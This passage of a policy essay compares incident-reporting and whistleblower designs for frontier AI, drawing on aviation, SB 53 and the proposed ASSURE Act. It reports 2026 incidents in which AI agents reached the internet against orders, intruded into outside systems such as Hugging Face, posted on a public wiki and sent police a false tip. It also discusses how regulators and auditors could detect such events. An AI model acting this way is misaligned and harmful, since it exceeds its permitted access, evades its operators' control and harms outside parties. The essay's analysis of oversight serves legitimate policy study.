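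Aviation manages this conflict partly by assigning reporting, investigation and punishment to different bodies. In the United States, NASA collects the reports, removes identifying details and destroys the originals. Independent investigators work out the causes of accidents, and in Europe they have full access to their country's database of reports. The FAA and the courts can still punish serious misconduct, using evidence from other sources.

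This separation is incomplete in practice. The Commission's evaluation found that only seven countries had any arrangement between their aviation authorities and courts about the use of reports. In other countries, pilots had to trust prosecutors to show restraint.

### Companies that anyone could identify

Removing names from reports, as this system does, would fail with frontier AI. It works reasonably well in aviation, where NASA receives more than 100,000 reports a year from people across the whole industry. Even there, the Commission found that readers could sometimes work out who was involved in a report from a small organisation. There are so few frontier developers that almost every useful report would have this problem.

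A ban on using reports as evidence doesn't require anonymity, though. SB 53 has no such ban, but a state could promise not to use a prompt report against the company that sent it and still sue if it learned of misconduct from an employee or a victim.

A promise of leniency would be worth little to companies at current fines. If reporting costs a company $50 million, mostly through publicity, lawsuits and delay, waiving a $1 million fine only reduces the cost to $49 million. Leniency can encourage reporting only if the penalty it replaces is large, so a legislature that wanted to copy the FAA's bargain would have to raise fines first.

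The FAA's five-year condition wouldn't fit AI companies either. Most pilots can go five years without a violation, but OpenAI and Anthropic each had several incidents in 2026 alone. If one of those counted as a violation, the company would get no leniency for any incident in the next five years. A rule for AI could instead deny leniency to a company that repeats a failure after reporting it.

Europe's protection for individuals would transfer more easily. It covers contractors and near misses, which California's whistleblower rules largely leave out, and it applies even if the employer knows who made the report. The duty on individuals may also help, because an engineer is less likely to seem disloyal for reporting an escaped agent if the law requires it. However, legal protection may not stop a determined employer from punishing people who report, and some industry representatives told the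 Commission of cases that appeared to contradict the rules.

### Whether anyone reads the reports

More reports help only if officials have time to read them. At NASA, two analysts screen each report within five working days. In 2023, NASA's analysts screened 408 reports each working day. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and can phone the person who filed a report to clarify details. They choose some reports for full analysis and warn the responsible organisation about urgent hazards. By the end of 2023 they had issued 7,436 warnings, about one for every 280 reports.

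European authorities have struggled more. They told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left little time for analysis, and some lacked the money or skills for it. Data quality checks were mostly manual. The Commission saw no clear improvement in analysis and follow-up, even though the number of reports had risen by more than 40%. At one workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives found it unclear what happened to reports after they sent them.

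People who hear nothing back may stop reporting. In *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, a study of HIV treatment in Uganda, health workers described lack of feedback as a major discouragement. One who had sent the regulator several reports about the drug dolutegravir and seen no result said, "After a while we quit reporting." In *Adverse event reporting practices in drug-resistant tuberculosis facilities across South Africa*, 86.2% of health workers who had reported a reaction had received no feedback from a regulator. Both studies rely on what health workers said, so they don't establish how many reports were lost this way. A company with a legal duty to report can't stop, but its staff may put less effort into reports they think nobody reads.

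A regulator for frontier AI would need fewer people than NASA but more specialised ones. Suppose developers sent it 800 near-miss reports a year. If two people each spent half a day on every report, screening would take 800 working days, or about four full-time staff. If the regulator also checked 5% of the reports against the developers' raw logs, and each check took 20 working days, it would need about four more.

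Such checks would catch omissions like Cruise's, but a 5% chance of a check would often be too low to deter them. If reporting honestly would cost a company $50 million and being caught would cost it $200 million, the regulator would have to check more than a quarter of the reports, which would take at least 18 staff instead of four. If being caught would cost more than $1 billion, checking 5% would be enough. Officials would also have to sample logs that no report mentioned to find incidents that a company had not reported at all.

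## How would different mixes of reporting and whistleblowing perform?

California's legislature will soon have to decide how far to rely on companies' own reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), introduced on 7 December, would widen the duty to report, strengthen whistleblower protection and place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. Nobody can test these measures in advance, but the dates of the 2026 incidents allow a rough estimate of what a regulator would have heard under different laws, and when.

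### Four designs

Each design below simplifies a law that exists or a reform that somebody has proposed.

- California's current law. Developers report only a few kinds of incident, mostly ones that have already hurt somebody. The law mainly protects employees whose work, as CalMatters (2025) puts it, involves assessing the risk of such incidents.
- A broad duty. Developers also report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. They send a short notice within 72 hours of noticing the event and a fuller report within 30 days. Employees get no new protection.
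- Protected insiders. Companies report little, but any employee or contractor can safely tell the authorities about a danger, whether or not it breaks a law, and can earn a reward.
- A combined system. The broad duty and the protected insiders operate together, and the regulator can demand records and send in outside auditors.

The 72-hour and 30-day limits are assumptions, borrowed from New York's law and Europe's aviation rules. GovAI's seven recommendations would create much of the combined system, including independent investigations and rules on which data developers must preserve, but they don't include protection for insiders. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, found whistleblower protection in most frameworks for frontier AI but not in New York's RAISE Act, so insiders there will have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

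### The 2026 incidents under each design

Hoefer also describes an incident in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

The table estimates when a regulator would have heard of this and other events. The insider dates are the earliest possible, because nobody is known to have come forward.

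| Event, and when the company noticed | California's current law | Broad duty | Protected insiders | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board and forbidden internet access (OpenAI, late May) | No report | By early June | From late May | By early June, perhaps sooner |
| Posts on the German wiki (OpenAI, probably by 21 June) | No report | By 24 June | From 21 June | By 24 June, perhaps sooner |
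| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI, 20 July) | No report | By 23 July | From 20 July | By 23 July, perhaps sooner |
| Intrusion in January (Anthropic, after 21 July) | No report | By early August | From late July | By early August, perhaps months sooner |
| False police tip in July (Anthropic, late September) | No report | By early October | From late September | By early October, perhaps months sooner |
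| Cryptographic weaknesses (several companies, dates withheld) | No report | No report | Unclear | Only if the duty covers capabilities |

The entries for California's current law are nearly certain, since state officials have said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold and none of the other events injured anybody. The dates under the broad duty can be calculated, but they hold only if someone at the company judges the event reportable. That judgement was the weak point at OpenAI for both the message board and the wiki.

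The wording of the duty therefore matters more than the deadline. A 72-hour limit would have produced a report of the Hugging Face attack two days after OpenAI announced it, and a 24-hour limit would have produced one the same day. A notice in early June, about five weeks before the break-in, would have helped more.

The voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October may already contain suitable wording. Hoefer explains that their term "control incident" covers any case where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an agent got onto the internet against orders, the event would meet one of these definitions, and nobody would first have to decide whether the agent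 had deceived its developer or might kill 50 people. The word "significant" still leaves some discretion. The definition also excludes cases in which an attacker was directing the agent, so a law would need a separate rule for those.

An early notice might still have achieved little. In June it would have been a few lines about agents leaving each other notes, and an official with no power to ask questions could not have followed it up. If the official could demand records, they might have asked how the agents had reached the internet and whether anyone had fixed the flaw. But this is conjecture, because OpenAI's own staff looked at some of the same activity and did not stop the tests.

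The estimates for insiders are even more speculative. Better protection removes the fear of dismissal, but the people who saw the message board don't seem to have kept quiet out of fear. A reward might have made them look harder, but it would have to be a fixed payment because a near miss usually brings no fine to share. Relying on insiders alone also has a weakness when the law requires companies to report very little. A company that stays silent then usually breaks no rule, so an employee who exposes the silence gives the regulator nothing to enforce.

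The "perhaps sooner" entries depend on auditors finding events the company overlooked. Anthropic's January intrusion sat in its test records for about six months, and anybody sampling those records during that time could have found it. But Anthropic's first search missed one of its four intrusions, and an auditor would probably have missed some of these events too.

RubyGems isn't in the table because there is no firm evidence that OpenAI knew what its agents had done there before outside researchers published their findings. If it didn't know, neither a reporting duty nor an insider could have helped.

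### The cryptography findings under each design

No reporting rule triggered by incidents would have required disclosure of the cryptographic weaknesses, because nothing had gone wrong. The federal government learned of them because the companies volunteered the information.

Insiders could have told the government if the companies had not. But a tip that explains a new way to break encryption is itself dangerous, and a reward would encourage people to copy the details as proof. An employee could more safely report only that the finding exists and let officials inspect it at the company.

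The ASSURE Act would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and again before release. That comes closer to covering a discovery of this kind, but the first assessment might come too early, because the companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A duty to report such capabilities would fit better in federal law, because the National Security Agency, which already advises people on replacing weak encryption, is a more natural recipient than California's emergency office.

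### Why the routes overlap

Suppose, for illustration, that a company notices half of all the events a regulator should hear about. Of the events it notices, the company reports 60% and insiders independently disclose 40%. The regulator misses a noticed event only if both stay silent, which happens 24% of the time (40% × 60%). It therefore learns of 76% of noticed events, or 38% of all events.

| Version of the example | Share of all events that reach the regulator |
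|---|---|
| Company reports alone | 30% |
| Company reports and insiders | 38% |
| The same, but insiders disclose 80% of noticed events | 46% |
| The same as the 38% case, plus an independent outside route that catches 30% of all events | 57% |
| The same as the 38% case, but the company notices 80% of events | 61% |

Doubling the insiders' disclosure rate adds only eight percentage points, partly because many of the extra tips concern events the company has already reported. Insiders also can't disclose what nobody inside has noticed, which is the bigger limit. Even perfect reporting and whistleblowing laws would let the regulator learn of only 50% of events in this example. An outside route adds 19 points because it also covers the half that insiders don't notice, and better monitoring adds even more.

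In practice, the two routes are less independent than this. Employees and managers often agree about what matters, as they seem to have done at OpenAI in June. Suppose insiders still disclose 40% of noticed events overall, but 60% of those the company reports and only 10% of those it withholds. The regulator then hears of 32% of all events, two percentage points more than from company reports alone. Tips are most valuable when they are about something management has decided not to report, so an agency might reward such tips more generously.

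The 30% for the outside route is also generous, because independent researchers can't find an incident that stays on a developer's own network. For those incidents, the only outside route is someone with access to the company's systems.

Other people have reached similar conclusions without the arithmetic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* proposes a package in which whistleblowers and outside evaluators supply information beyond what developers disclose, and a reporting system tracks harm after release. That leaves a gap, because most of the incidents of 2026 happened before release. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* praises the experts for stressing whistleblowing but argues that they fell short of international best practice. Whistleblower advocates don't want whistleblowing to replace reporting, though. According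 to CalMatters, the open letter that Daniel Kokotajlo and other AI company employees signed called for an adverse event reporting system as well as protection for themselves.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims about those practices. The report acknowledges that California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a large qualification, because a law that doesn't require companies to report the year's best-known incident produces little evidence about incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI,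 all of which have a stake in the outcome.

### What the ASSURE Act would change

The ASSURE Act, also known as AB 1, comes closest to the combined system. Its definition of a critical safety incident would include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have to report within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour instead of 24 if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services, which now has no power to ask questions, would gain the power to issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also promises stronger whistleblower protection, though the bill's summary doesn't mention rewards.

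A one-hour deadline will produce very thin reports, because engineers may still be trying to stop the model and can usefully say only that something is happening and whom to call. These reports are worth having, provided the law also requires a fuller account later.

The evaluators are the bigger change. The state would assign them to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, so a company could not pick a lenient one. Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, the evaluators would not have to worry about future invitations.

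California has begun to prepare for outside AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recently signed laws. SB 813 covers independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. AI safety groups supported SB 813 and several technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that OpenAI backed bills on both subjects. In November the governor's administration recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory outside oversight and a power to shut down dangerous models.

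Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1, apart from technical issues he expects the legislature to fix, and hopes it will pass in similar form. The bill's sponsors include the state's Attorney General and Department of Justice, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. But legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before passing it, so AB 1's final reporting terms may be narrower.

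### OpenAI's narrower proposal

OpenAI used to oppose most rules of this kind. In August 2025 it warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making anyone safer (OpenAI, 2025). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models in training and testing and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks 18 days earlier.

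The proposal defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack and the intrusions by Anthropic's models. It would exclude the message board, which was inside OpenAI, and the German wiki, which had no controls to get past because anyone could edit it. It would probably also exclude the false police tip and the 20 visa applications. OpenAI published this definition two weeks before Reuters revealed the wiki episode, which the company had not disclosed.

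There are innocent reasons for a narrow definition, since it is easier to apply and to get through a legislature. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has often criticised OpenAI, welcomed the central request. He thought it helped for OpenAI to say that a model can be dangerous before release, which is still a new idea to many policymakers. But a reporting rule based on this definition would mainly catch break-ins, which usually have a victim who might come forward anyway.

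A more common suspicion is that OpenAI wants rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, head of an AI control company, warning of a regulatory "moat". OpenAI had said that stronger security for its tests caused great cost and delay, and in 2025 it had argued that early-stage companies often couldn't afford to comply with regulation. Kimura accepted that the rules might protect OpenAI from competition and still be necessary.

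The strength of the suspicion depends on who has to comply. Thomas Woodside, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 53, told Fortune (2025) that worries about start-ups were "overblown", because the law covers only companies whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That reply is weaker for the ASSURE Act. According to Mowshowitz, the Act would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present one, and measure a company's size by research spending instead of revenue. A start-up with no sales and a research budget of $200 million would not count as large under SB 53 but would under the new bill. Mowshowitz replies that the burdens still fall only on frontier developers, and that the bill would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. He is right that companies below the threshold would be spared, but a fixed cost would still burden the smallest companies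 above it the most.

### Reports for learning and reports for punishment

The combined system tries both to help the industry learn and to hold companies responsible. These aims conflict because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries try to do both, and they suggest a separate system for each. They add that separate channels for different groups can also bring in more information. The US aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes, with different ones for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

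The ASSURE Act seems to take the opposite approach. SB 53 already sends reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the bill would let that office issue emergency orders. If the reports keep going there, an engineer who describes a near miss frankly will know that the office could order the company to act on it. That is sensible for an incident in progress, but near misses might be better reported to a separate body with no power to punish, as pilots report to NASA.

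Frank reports also create legal risk because, as Hoefer notes, plaintiffs and prosecutors want exactly such an account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which limit the legal consequences of early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes similar protection, along with a kind of bond for voluntary schemes, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. If a company had paid $100 million and got back $20 million a year, concealing an incident after two years would put the remaining $60 million at risk without a lawsuit, far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

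Safe harbours could also deprive victims of evidence. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* criticises the state's experts for saying almost nothing about when developers should pay for harm. The threat of large damages makes concealment more expensive if discovered, but also makes frank reporting more expensive. One compromise would keep the report itself out of court while letting victims obtain the underlying logs and messages.

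### Trivial reports, cost and secrets

Critics of a broad reporting duty fear that it would overwhelm the regulator. Arnold and Llerena propose rapid notice of severe incidents and periodic totals for the rest, but regulators would still need a rule for separating the two. A law could require individual notices only when an agent had reached an outside system or defeated a security control, and monthly counts by type for everything else. The counts would also be useful because, as Hoefer points out, a large collection of incidents shows which alarming events rarely lead to harm and which failures keep recurring.

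Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report can mislead a regulator. A developer that improved its monitoring might report twice as many near misses while becoming safer, and penalizing high counts would encourage it to monitor less carefully.

Filing a short notice is cheap. If each notice took an employee one day, at a cost of $2,000, 800 notices a year would cost the whole industry $1.6 million. Continuous monitoring costs far more, as do evaluators who need offices, access to models and someone to answer their questions. The cost of monitoring is therefore a weak argument against requiring companies to report what they have already noticed.

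Protecting secrets is harder in the combined system than in the others because more people see sensitive material. Evaluators inside a company might learn its training methods, and some may later want jobs with its rivals. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, offers a partial model because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Evaluators would also need conflict-of-interest rules, and perhaps a period during which they couldn't work for a competitor.

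Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share some of this material with one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes their voluntary agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is unclear how much the companies have used the agreement. Still, it is hard for them to argue that such information is too sensitive for a regulator when they have agreed to share it with competitors.

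### Models that no developer monitors

None of the four designs works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't see what a downloaded model does, so nobody at the company notices incidents that management could report or an employee could disclose.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that attention to the Hugging Face attack has obscured this problem. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, that could change its strategy as it spread. By early 2026, people had also deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute do not cover many of the models that could run these tools. In SB 53's findings,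 as they appear in AGORA's copy of the text, the legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

In the earlier example, if the developer noticed only 5% of events instead of half, company reports and insiders together would reveal about 4% of all events. Adding an outside route that caught 30% of all events would raise that to 33%, so the total would depend almost entirely on the outside route.

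Matias and Zhang would spread reporting along the whole supply chain, which could include the businesses that build agents on a model, the cloud companies that run them and the organisations that use them. They would decide whom to cover by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls, rather than by training compute. Wei and Heim found a precedent in pesticides, which also do harm far from the manufacturer. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and several government departments all contribute information about pesticides.

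A supply-chain duty would still miss people who run a model on their own computers and do not want to be found. Only victims could report them, and as Hugging Face discovered in July, a victim may not know whose agent attacked it. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to whoever is responsible. Tracing would be easier for a model that runs on a company's servers than for one that a criminal has downloaded and altered.

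The designs differ less before release. While an open-weight model is still inside the company, its developer can test it and report what it can do, and employees can warn the authorities, just as at any other developer. Early warning matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw a model once people have copied it.
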